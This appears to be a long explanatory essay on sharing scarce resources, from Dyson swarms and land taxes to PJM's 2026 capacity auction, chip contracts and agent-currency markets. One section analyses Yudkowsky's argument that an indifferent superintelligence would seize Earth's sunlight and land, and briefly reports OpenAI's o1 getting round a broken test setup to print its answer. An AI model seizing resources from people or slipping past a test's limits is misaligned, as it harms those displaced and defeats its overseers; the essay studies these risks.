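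*Opportunity for Land Value Tax in New Zealand* (Hoskins, 2026) reports that the Opportunity Party won about 6% of the vote on 7 November 2026. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon needs the party's support to stay in power, according to Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). But the five demands the party calls non-negotiable don't mention a land tax, so it could easily drop the idea in coalition talks.

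The Australian state of Victoria is already planning to scale back its land tax by raising the value at which the tax begins back to A$300,000, which will free about 250,000 people from it. Fahey (2026) reports and criticizes the plan in *Land tax retreat is a betrayal of working Victorians*, written on behalf of a group that campaigns for land taxes.

Even a willing government would need years to introduce a land value tax. *Land value tax could take five years to implement, says BoE* (Loc, 2026) reports that John Gieve, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, favours replacing Britain's property taxes with a land value tax but expects preparation to take three to five years. In an economy growing by 40% a year, output would be 2.7 to 5.4 times as large by the time the tax began.

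## The Sun and space: would a powerful AI leave anything for others?

Space offers far more room and energy than Earth. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 21 trillion times as much power as people use, and nearly all of it goes into empty space. Some people who want faster AI development therefore argue that a powerful AI system could get whatever it wanted from the rest of the solar system, so it would have no reason to take what people on Earth need.

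Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied to this argument in 2024. His *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares such an AI to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use all of that light would give up only that fraction by leaving Earth's share alone. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't unless he has some reason to want to, and Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of an AI sparing Earth's sunlight.

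Yudkowsky claims only that the size of a fortune doesn't make its owner want to spend part of it on a particular person. This is consistent with Arnault giving some money away.

### How to build a swarm of collectors

An AI could capture most of the Sun's light with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to build one by taking Mercury apart. Half of Mercury's mass, about 1.65 × 10²³ kilograms, would make enough iron mirrors, each half a millimetre thick, to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance. The mirrors would focus sunlight onto power plants. If a third of the energy became useful power, the swarm would supply about 7 trillion times the power people use today.

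Work would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the power would launch material into space, which takes about 9 million joules per kilogram, and the rest would go into processing or be lost as heat. Factories would take five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in place.

Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,200 watts per square metre, so the first panels would produce 3 gigawatts, enough to launch about 34 kilograms of material a second. Over five years that comes to 5 million tonnes. The usable half would make nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors, which would power further launches. On these assumptions, the swarm would settle into doubling about every eight months. Armstrong and Sandberg find that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material leaving in the last four years.

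Heat is the weak point of this schedule. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, points out that the swarm would eventually send so much power to Mercury that the launch equipment would melt. If the Sun's whole output ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin, while even the most heat-resistant materials melt at around 4,000. If every joule spent on lifting material produced another joule of heat, disassembly would take about 53 years with the surface kept at 4,000 kelvin, and about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin, roughly where rock melts.

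However, the swarm may not need that much metal. Armstrong and Sandberg expect most of each mirror to be a film only a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by stiffer struts. If the collectors took just 1% of Mercury's mass, lifting it at 2,000 kelvin would take about 14 years. The objection casts doubt on dismantling the whole planet in 31 years, but it doesn't rule out building a swarm within decades of the first fully automated factory on Mercury.

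People on Earth might notice very little for most of that time. A swarm that doubled every eight months would go from blocking 1% of the Sun's light to blocking nearly all of it in less than five years.

### What it would cost to spare Earth

Yudkowsky's $77 counts only the light that hits Earth. To leave Earth that light, a swarm of solar collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have to give up much more, because a collector that blocks light headed for Earth also catches light headed elsewhere.

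If the Sun were a single point of light, collectors would only have to stay off the thin line between the Sun and Earth. That line sweeps out a full circle each year as Earth moves, so collectors that couldn't move aside would have to leave open a band 0.005 degrees wide, or about 4 parts in 100,000 of the sphere.

But the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and Earth gets light from every part of the Sun's disc. Such a narrow gap would expose only a thin strip of the Sun, and Earth would receive less than 1% of its normal sunlight. The gap would have to be a band about 0.85 degrees wide, or 0.7% of the sphere, to keep the whole disc visible from Earth. If the collectors could move aside, they would need to leave only a round hole that followed Earth.

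| What the swarm leaves open | Share of the Sun's light | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that hits Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion | $77 |
| A moving hole with the whole Sun in view | 1.4 parts in 100,000 | $2.3 million |
| A fixed band, if the Sun were a point | 4 parts in 100,000 | $7 million |
| A fixed band with the whole Sun in view | 0.7% | $1.3 billion |

A second ring of collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch most of the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth, though building it would take more material.

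Even the fixed band would be hard to keep clear. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so every orbiting collector would cross the band twice per orbit. Collectors could stay out of it if they were light enough to hover on the pressure of sunlight, but a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick is too heavy. Heavier collectors would need to steer, or keep to orbits timed so that they never passed between Earth and the Sun.

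The AI would also have to deal with the swarm's heat. Nearly all the energy the collectors caught would end up as infrared radiation. If it spread evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much heat from the swarm as it now does from the Sun, on top of the sunlight through the gap. By the heat-balance formula used earlier for waste heat on Earth, this would warm the planet by more than 50 °C. Sparing Earth would therefore take deliberate design and constant upkeep. This would take few resources compared with the whole swarm, but an AI that was merely indifferent to people wouldn't do it by accident.

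### Why gains from trade may not protect people

Perhaps people could pay for their sunlight through trade. Under the principle of comparative advantage, which economists have known for two centuries, a country can gain from trading with a partner that is worse at producing everything, as long as each concentrates on what it gives up least to make. MIRI's essay gives an example with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of work and the other needs 50. If the first makes extra buns and swaps them for hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

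The principle implies that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than taking the partner's land. Suppose a farmer can sell an AI system goods worth 10 units a year, and the AI could earn 1,000 a year by covering the farmer's field with its own machines. Both sides gain from trading if the only alternative is to ignore each other. But the AI gains more by seizing the field if that costs it less than about 990 units a year. Yudkowsky's historical examples are the Native Americans, whose land was worth more to European settlers than trade with them, and horses, which became worth less than their feed once people had cars.

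If courts reliably enforced the farmer's ownership, the AI would instead have to rent the field, and the farmer could charge up to 1,000 units for it, a hundred times what the goods would earn. When land is worth much more than its owner's labour, others have a strong reason to seize it unless property rights are secure. People's safety would therefore depend on who enforces those rights, which the theory of comparative advantage does not address.

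### Goals that level off and goals that never do

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the AI always having a use for more sunlight. An AI with an insatiable goal, such as making as many copies of something as possible, would. But an AI whose only aim is to keep one hospital running needs a limited amount of power, medicine and equipment, and sunlight beyond that wouldn't help it.

Suppose two AI systems can either split a resource equally or fight over it. One is sure to win, but the fight would destroy 30 units. The table shows what the winner gains by seizing everything, first if units beyond 100 add nothing to its goal, and then if every unit is worth the same.

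| Total | Equal share | Left after seizing all | Gain if the goal levels off at 100 | Gain if the goal is insatiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 200 | 100 | 170 | 0 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 970 | 0 | 470 |

When the total is 120, both kinds of system gain from a fight. At 200, the system whose goal levels off already has all it can use, so it no longer has a motive to attack. Abundance gives the insatiable system a stronger motive, because it could win more while the fight would still destroy the same amount. If fighting instead destroyed a fixed fraction of everything, abundance would not affect the insatiable system's choice.

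MIRI's essay gives several reasons to expect AI systems to have insatiable goals. The simplest is commercial. If a company's AI settled in the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Yudkowsky also describes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model found a way to start it and made it print the answer. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems makes models persistent, but it doesn't show that their goals are insatiable, because the model had a goal it could finish and did finish.

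A stronger reason is that training may leave an AI with a jumble of goals. If it has a hundred and only one has no limit on the resources it can use, the AI may soon satisfy the other 99 and spend everything left over on that one. Yudkowsky adds that even an AI that tries to minimize its own effort might build a successor that doesn't, since that could be the easiest way to get its work done.

Rivalry could have the same effect on systems whose own goals level off. The essay *On Eating the Sun* predicts that machines will consume most of the Sun within 10,000 years. If many AI systems compete, it argues, each will need more machines to keep up with the others. If they act as one, they will have time to be careful, but the essay still predicts that they will use the Sun, because they could convert the machines to other purposes later. The argument about competition is convincing, but the argument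 about unified systems assumes that the decision is reversible, and it wouldn't be for anyone who depended on sunlight in the meantime.

### What might hold such a system back

The most hopeful reply to Yudkowsky is that an AI might care about people slightly, and slight concern may be enough because people need so little. If an AI controlled the Sun's entire output, a billionth of it would be about twice the sunlight that falls on Earth. Yudkowsky asks why the solar system needs to be large at all if an AI does care, since 800 gigawatts, about 100 watts per person, would power everyone's body, and that is a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Size matters because an AI that cares only a little will make only small sacrifices, and the more it has elsewhere, the smaller a sacrifice it is to leave Earth alone.

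How much an AI would need to care depends on the details. A billionth would not be enough for the moving hole, which requires about 14,000 times as much, let alone the fixed band. Timing matters even more. An AI that already ran a swarm could spare Earth while giving up almost nothing, but when an AI was just starting out, nearly all existing mines, factories and power stations would be on Earth. Leaving them alone could slow it down badly just when a rival might overtake it. There are also countless other things an AI might care about slightly. But people are hardly a random choice of beneficiary, since AI systems learn from human writing and people would be asking to keep something they already have.

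While AI systems rely on people to run power stations and chip factories, taking things from those people by force would also be self-defeating. Full automation would remove that protection. A swarm of solar collectors could also take Earth's sunlight without an invasion. To stop it, people on Earth would have to attack a vast number of collectors tens of millions of kilometres away, and they might have less than five years to organise the attack.

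A third possibility is that several AI systems would restrain one another. An AI that let a rival rob the weak might worry about being robbed if it later became weak. Even insatiable systems would have reason to avoid war. If two are evenly matched, each would have a 50% chance of winning what remains after a war, which is worth less than a guaranteed half of everything because war destroys resources.

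However, strong parties can keep the peace among themselves while dividing up what belongs to weaker ones, as European powers often did with other people's land. An agreement would protect people only if at least one strong party insisted on including them. Insisting wouldn't have to weaken that party relative to its rivals, because if ten rival systems all gave up 0.7% of their sunlight, none would fall behind the others. A system that did so alone would lose ground.

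It therefore matters whom these systems work for. Yudkowsky means AI systems that care about nobody on Earth. If the systems faithfully served human principals, those principals would all want daylight, so protecting it would be the easiest part of any deal, though the systems could still fight over the rest of the Sun's energy.

### The reachable universe is finite

Energy use would have to double about 44 times from today's level to consume the Sun's entire output. That would take about 1,040 years at 3% annual growth, about 220 years at 15%, and 44 years if energy use doubled every year. An economy doubling every year would need a second Sun one year later, but the next-nearest star is 4.25 light years away. From then on the speed of light would limit growth, because a civilisation spreading at a constant speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time, which is far slower than doubling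 every year.

The expansion of the universe also limits how much anyone can ever reach. Gravity holds neighboring galaxies together in groups, but the groups are moving apart at an increasing rate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that even light sent today could never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies people can currently observe lie within that distance.

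A simplified calculation shows why the limit exists. In the far future, distances between galaxy groups will double about every 12 billion years. If they already did, a light beam sent today would cross about 8.7 billion light years in its first 12 billion years, measured on a map of where galaxies are now. By then galaxy groups would be twice as far apart, so the beam would cross only half as much of the map in the next 12 billion years, about 4.3 billion light years, and about 2.2 billion in the 12 billion years after that. The total would never exceed about 17 billion light years.

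This limit would disappear if the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that such a horizon exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates. Ord acknowledges some evidence against the standard cosmological model.

Spacecraft can't reach as far as light can. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 50% of the speed of light could reach about 116 million bright galaxies, rising to 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could copy itself on arrival. Launching them would take the swarm's full output for at most six hours, although this depends on rockets and self-copying machines that nobody has built. With 500-tonne machines, it could take more than 11,000 years.

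An insatiable AI would lose little by waiting to expand, because galaxies slip out of reach slowly. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, so a thousand-year delay would put only one part in five million out of reach. Rivals are a much stronger reason to hurry. Armstrong and Sandberg describe civilisations that would be content to leave the universe empty but claim it anyway, in case someone else gets there first and uses it against them. The probes each one sends in defence look like an attack to the others.

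### Who may claim space

The main law on the subject, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, lets every country explore and use space but forbids any of them to claim territory there. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. It does not clearly settle who owns material that a company digs up, but a 2015 American law allows US citizens to own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other bodies. On that view, a company could take Mercury apart and own all the metal without owning the planet.

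The usual rule for orbits and radio frequencies favours whoever files first. Governments submit their satellite operators' plans to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and later systems generally have to avoid interfering with earlier ones.

Plans for orbital data centres are now testing these rules. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, approved SpaceX's plan for a million of them. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Marcia Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). These deadlines are meant to stop companies from holding frequencies they aren't using. They make hoarding harder, but still favour whichever company can launch fastest.

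The FCC's older procedure gave competitors more of a chance. When the FCC accepted the first application for a frequency band, it set a cut-off date for similar ones and considered them together in one round. Taking part in these rounds is now optional, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The FCC's notice of SpaceX's application shows that the company had already asked to skip the round for its data centres.

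These companies will run short of good places near Earth to collect sunlight, not of sunlight itself. If each of SpaceX's million planned satellites collected 100 kilowatts, together they would use less than a thousandth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. Many of the planned systems would use dawn-dusk orbits, which follow the line between day and night and so get almost constant sunlight. Shi and Christensen (2026), in *To ODC or not to ODC*, count plans for 88,000 satellites from Starcloud, 51,600 from Blue Origin and 20,000 from Cowboy Space, as well as smaller Chinese, Indian and Japanese projects. By comparison, just over 15,000 satellites were active in May 2026.

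Shi and Christensen warn that the FCC and the ITU mainly manage radio interference and may not adequately manage physical crowding. The new satellites would send much of their data by laser, which falls partly outside the existing rules. So a company could avoid interfering with anyone's radio signals and still fill the orbits that others need. Crowding may not become urgent right away, since Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* forecasts that orbital data centres will provide little of the world's computing before 2030.

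First-come rules would lead to a far more uneven split if the swarm's collectors could copy themselves. If two AI systems each doubled their collectors every eight months and one started two years earlier, the earlier one would have eight times as many for as long as both kept growing. When there was no room for more collectors, it would hold nearly 90% of the swarm.

The alternative is to agree on shares before anyone can take them. The ITU already does this on a small scale by reserving some frequencies and positions in geostationary orbit for every country, including those with no satellites. A similar rule could give each country or person a share of the Sun's output, or of the galaxies beyond our own. An equal split of the 4.1 billion galaxies within reach of the fastest probes would give everyone alive today about half a galaxy each.

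Such a deal would be easiest to reach before anyone knew who was ahead. Suppose five contenders each have a 20% chance of winning everything, but racing would destroy a tenth of the prize. Racing is then worth 18% of the original prize to each contender on average, so even an insatiable one should prefer a guaranteed fifth. Once one of them has a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 81% to it, and it has no reason to accept a fifth.

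An early agreement would still need someone able to enforce it later. Inspectors could compare the number of collectors with each party's allowance, but a system that broke the limit could double its swarm in eight months. The others would therefore have to agree on a response in advance and keep enough power of their own to carry it out.

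## How chips, memory and electricity were shared out in 2026

In 2026, AI companies competed with one another and with everyone else for memory chips, processors and electricity. Factories and power stations could not expand fast enough to supply them all. Most memory chips and processors went to buyers with long-term contracts, while electricity was allocated through an auction and a queue. The American government restricted who could use some chips, and local voters restricted where companies could build data centres.

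### Memory chips and the buyers without contracts

Phones, laptops and AI servers all need two kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND keeps files when the power is off. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a December forecast by the market research firm IDC. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now account for about half of the available capacity for both kinds of chip.

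Suppose factories can make 100 units of memory, and contracts cover 50 of them. If output falls by 10%, the contract holders still get their 50 units, but the supply left for everyone else falls by 20%, from 50 units to 40.

In the phone market, the people who lose out are mostly those who buy the cheapest models.

| | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smartphones | 1,267 million | 953 million | −25% |
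| Under $200 | 533 million | 180 million | −66% |
| $200 or more | 734 million | 773 million | +5% |
| Average price | $455 | $682 | +50% |

The third row and the 2025 price follow from IDC's other figures. Sales of phones at $200 or more would grow slightly, so phones under $200 account for the whole decline. Some of those will have risen in price rather than disappeared, since a phone that goes from $180 to $210 moves from one row to the other. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average price also rises when cheap models drop out, even if no phone changes price. The 50% increase therefore overstates how much more a buyer would pay for the same phone.

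Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory makes up more of their price. An extra $40 of memory adds 27% to the price of a $150 phone but only 4% to that of a $1,000 one. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% in 2027 and Android shipments by 15.8%. Computer shipments are also forecast to fall, by 13.9% in 2026 and another 11.2% in 2027.

These forecasts have changed a lot. In August, IDC expected phone shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *The budget Android phone is quietly on its way to extinction*). By December it expected a fall of 14%, but had cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones.

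IDC doesn't expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028, and some industry sources say 2029 or 2030. Even then, new capacity will probably go to AI and other servers first. Contracts may still help phone buyers eventually, because a memory maker with guaranteed customers can more safely spend billions on a new factory, but a factory that opens in 2029 won't help someone who needs a $100 phone in 2027.

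### Reserving processors years ahead

AI companies reserve processors and data centres in much the same way, on an even larger scale. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed commitments to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, the company would take 13 years to earn that much, so the commitments only make sense if it keeps growing quickly.

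Buying at short notice is also expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it attributed mainly to costly short-term computing contracts. A company can reserve too much and owe money for machines it doesn't need, or reserve too little and have to pay whatever the owners of spare machines ask.

A large commitment to buy helps a supplier borrow money and build, but a university or new company may then find the next few years of output already sold. A buyer's ability to make such a commitment depends on investors' confidence, which is at best a rough guide to whose work would do the most good.

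### How the electricity auction works

Data centres also need power, and many in the eastern United States get it through PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Through its capacity auction, PJM pays power stations to promise to be available when demand is highest. The stations earn money separately for the electricity they generate.

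PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve, and asks for offers to supply the total. It takes the cheapest offers first, and every seller it accepts normally gets the same price. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts (MW). One plant offers 60 MW at $50 a day for each megawatt, another offers 30 at $100, and a third offers 20 at $300. The town needs half of what the third plant offers, so all three get $300. If the town needed 120 MW, it would be 10 short at any price, but the high price should encourage someone to build a fourth plant.

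In July, PJM (2026) announced that its auction for the year starting in June 2028 had secured 6,831 MW less than the 156,013 MW PJM wanted. The price reached the regulators' cap of $325 per megawatt per day, for a total of $16.4 billion over the year. The table, from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), covers the past five auctions. The reserve is the supply beyond forecast peak demand, and PJM sets the target so that shortages should force power cuts only about once in ten years.

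| Year of supply | Price per MW per day | Target reserve | Reserve obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

Data centres caused only part of the jump in 2025/26. PJM also adopted stricter estimates of how much each plant could contribute in an emergency, which reduced the supply on offer.

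PJM's capacity price has risen elevenfold, but this has so far attracted very little new supply. New plants and upgrades added 525 MW in the July auction, about half of what a one-gigawatt data centre would use. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, quoted in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), warns of "an intervention doom loop" and concludes that the system fails to bring in new capacity.

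PJM acknowledges that a price cap can reduce investment, but removing the cap added only 77 MW when PJM re-ran the auction. That was all the remaining year-round capacity on offer. The price in most of the region rose to $554.72, and the total bill rose by $13.3 billion, or about $173 million for each extra megawatt, because every existing plant also received the higher price.

This is strong evidence that higher prices couldn't have brought in much more supply in that auction, but weaker evidence that high prices can't increase supply in general. PJM warns that sellers might have made different offers without the cap, and owners might also start building if they expected high prices to last. PJM held the auction only 23 months before the plants had to be ready, instead of the usual three years or more, and most large power stations take longer than 23 months to build.

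The auction also fails to ration electricity among users, because data centres don't bid against households in it. Electricity suppliers pass the auction's cost on to their customers, including people who have never used AI. Data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, according to the market's independent monitor, as reported in Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Split evenly across the region's population, the data centres' share would be almost $475 a person, although some suppliers have their own plants or contracts that protect them from the auction price.

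Customers can take part by promising to use less electricity. In July, factories and other users offered to cut about 7,000 MW in emergencies, nearly 300 MW less than the year before. Another scheme, in which customers promise to cut back when electricity becomes expensive, received no offers.

### How the connection queue works

To connect a new power station to PJM's grid, the developer applies to PJM, whose engineers study whether the existing lines can carry the extra power and what upgrades the project would require. PJM has a backlog of these applications and is working with Google to speed up the studies with AI. It has also created a fast-track review, under which it will consider up to ten projects a year for two years, each of at least 250 MW and able to start within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*).

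Data centre developers usually apply to the local utility for power. Applying costs little compared with building a data centre, so a developer can apply in several places and build in only one. Utilities report their expected demand to PJM, the regional grid operator, which uses it to decide how much capacity to buy. According to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*, PJM executives have been warning that the resulting forecasts are irrationally high.

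PJM planned a special purchase to cover the July shortfall of about 6,800 MW, but utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large users. Analysts at the bank Jefferies now think PJM may need as little as 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). If they are right, more than nine-tenths of the shortfall came from demand that utilities no longer expect. That reduction is only about 4% of the capacity PJM wanted, so a small forecasting error can turn a minor shortage into a major one.

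PJM has had much less success in deciding who should go without power during a shortage. In January, PJM (2026) proposed that large users who brought their own new power supply could connect faster. Others could still connect, but PJM would cut them off first when power ran short. This seems sensible because it would let data centres use the grid during the many hours when it has plenty of spare power. But in October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the wholesale market, rejected most of the plan. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate among users.

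Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026) reports that FERC had already objected to how PJM would divide the cost of the special purchase. PJM revised that plan in late October and now hopes to start buying in March 2027. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) explains that the large users causing the shortfall are supposed to pay. But PJM has no authority to bill individual data centres, as a statement published by the American Public Power Association notes, so the states will have to make sure the data centres are charged.

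Some data centres can avoid part of the wait. FERC has told PJM to write clear rules for those built beside power stations. The law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* that a data centre which gets most of its power on site could accept a less reliable grid connection to get connected sooner. This suits a company training an AI model because, unlike a hospital, it can pause its work for an hour.

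### Licences and local votes

The American government restricts exports of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in other countries. An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An agency can put an interim final rule into force before dealing with public comments, so the government can very quickly change who gets chips.

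The rule can also hurt the companies it excludes. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. The rule does not increase the world's supply of chips. Other customers may rent the chips that Chinese companies give up, but the government did not choose those customers or ask who would use the chips best.

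Local voters have opposed data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on restricting them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

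A vote gives a say to people who would live next to a data centre but have no part in any contract for its chips. But it protects them better from noise and fumes than from high bills. The July auction set the same capacity price throughout PJM's region, so a town that turned away a data centre would still pay more if the company built it elsewhere in the region. Holding down the region's electricity demand would take many towns acting together.

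### Comparing the five rules

| Rule | Speed | Main waste | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The auction takes days, but new plants take years | Higher payments to plants that would have run anyway | Households that share the bill |
| Contract | As fast as two companies can agree | Capacity that the holder turns out not to need | Small or late buyers |
| Queue | Often years | Studies and plans for projects that nobody builds | Latecomers, however useful their projects |
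| Licence | Can change almost overnight | Idle chips and efforts to get around the rule | Companies from the wrong country |
| Vote | Has to wait for an election | Planning for sites that voters reject | Developers, and neighbours who live outside the boundary |

The price row describes PJM's auction, where buyers don't compete directly. If users did bid for electricity in a shortage, those with the least money would lose out. An AI company with a minor task to run could outbid a household that badly needed heating.

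A contract does the least harm if its holder can resell what it doesn't need. A company that has reserved 1,000 processors but can use only 700 could rent out the other 300. But if the highest bidder is a rival, the company may prefer to leave them idle. Queues waste less if applicants must pay a deposit that they lose when they withdraw, but a large deposit also keeps out serious applicants who lack cash.

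Capacity is also wasted because chips and electricity are allocated under different rules, though servers need both. Suppose two companies each want to run 100 servers. One has contracts for enough chips, both memory and processors, for 100 servers, but it is still in the queue for more power and has enough for only 40. The other has power for 100 but chips for only 40. Each can run only 40 servers, or 80 in total, although between them they have enough chips and power for 140. They could run all 140 by trading, but only if regulators let them transfer a grid connection or one company lets its rival use its site.

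### Shortages that construction can end

These shortages don't mean the world is close to running out of anything. Electricity demand in PJM's region was flat for so long that the record peak, about 165 gigawatts, dates from 2006. PJM expects demand to pass that record in 2028. In 2021 it forecast growth of 0.3% a year. It now forecasts 3.6% a year, or nearly 66 gigawatts over ten years, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. Anyone who relied on the 2021 forecast would have planned for growth of 3% over a decade instead of 42%.

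The extra 66 gigawatts is tiny compared with the limits on Earth's energy discussed earlier. At Binder's estimate of 40 watts per square metre, solar panels could supply that much on average from about 1,650 square kilometres, roughly a third of the area of Delaware, the smallest state PJM serves. Panels there would need more land because the skies are cloudier, and a lot of storage for winter nights. Developers could still find the land far more easily than they could get the transformers, permits and grid connections by next year.

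Such shortages get worse as growth speeds up. Suppose builders order only enough power stations to meet today's demand. If demand grows by 3.6% a year and the stations take four years to build, supply will cover 87% of demand when they open. If demand doubles every year, as it might in a self-copying economy, supply will cover only 25%, even if robots cut the building time to two years.

Builders could avoid this by ordering for future demand, but they would have to forecast it very accurately. At 3.6% growth, a six-month error in predicting when demand will reach a certain level leads them to build about 2% too much or too little. If demand doubles every year, the same error leaves supply about 30% too small or 41% too large. PJM's planned purchase may have shrunk from 6,800 MW to 630 MW because of a 4% change. In an economy that doubles every year, AI systems could face severe shortages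 of things that nature could supply in abundance, and the rules for sharing them would matter long before copper or sunlight ran out.

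## Auctions in which AI agents bid for their users

Only sellers compete in PJM's auction, so it decides which power stations get paid but not which users get electricity. An auction among users could decide who gets electricity, but the richest would usually win if they bid with ordinary money.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that all users start with the same amount of a special currency, which their AI agents would spend on things like computing power, private datasets or priority for urgent tasks. Agents could also pay each other to give way. If two users want the same holiday flat, one agent could give it up in return for some currency, then spend that on something its own user cares about more.

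The idea builds on the work of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island that nobody owns. Each survivor gets the same number of clamshells and uses them to bid for the land and everything on it. The division meets Dworkin's standard of fairness, the envy test, if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle of purchases than their own. Tomašev and colleagues count unspent currency as part of the bundle.

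Suppose Mira and Tom have 100 points each, and a laboratory offers 10 hours on a fast chip and 10 hours with a robot. Mira values a chip hour at 8 and a robot hour at 2, while Tom values them at 4 and 6. If every hour costs 10 points, Mira buys all the chip time and Tom buys all the robot time. Mira values her own bundle at 80 and Tom's at 20, and Tom values his own at 60 and Mira's at 40, so neither envies the other. Splitting everything equally would also avoid envy, but each would value their share at only 50.

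Now suppose Tom values a chip hour at 7 and a robot hour at 3. At the old prices both would want only chip time, so its price rises to 14 points and the price of robot time falls to 6. Mira buys 7.1 chip hours. Tom buys the other 2.9 and all the robot time. Tom values each bundle at 50, so he still has no reason to envy Mira. The test works because they have equal budgets and face the same prices, so each could have bought the other's bundle.

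An auction that uses points can fail when the only item for sale can't be divided. If Mira and Tom would each give all 100 of their points for the same medical appointment, the loser will keep 100 points but have nothing to spend them on. Keeping the points compensates the loser only if they can be used for something else, now or later.

### Markets inside computers

CommerceNet traces the idea of selling computer time this way to the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland, who auctioned slots on a shared machine in 1968. Twenty years later, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, the engineer behind the thousandfold argument, worked out how programs could trade with one another inside a computer. *Markets and Computation* describes their design, in which programs pay for the processor time and memory they use and pass the cost on to the programs they serve.

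A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering* (1988), proposes scheduling processor time by auction. A waiting program's bid can rise automatically until the processor accepts it, so even unimportant jobs run eventually. Programs also pay rent for memory, and the system evicts those that can't pay.

Prices would help programs make choices that a central scheduler handles badly. Suppose storing a result costs 2 points an hour, recalculating it costs 1 point, and other programs ask for it three times an hour. Storing it is cheaper, because recalculating it for every request would cost 3 points an hour. If scarce memory pushes the rent to 4 points, the program should delete the result and recalculate it when asked.

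Miller and Drexler also wanted to stop programs from getting more than their share by launching copies of themselves, which works when a scheduler gives every program an equal turn. In a market, each copy has to pay for what it uses, so a program gains nothing by copying itself. Equal budgets bring the problem back, because a user could register ten agents under false names and collect ten budgets.

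### Sharing in proportion to bids

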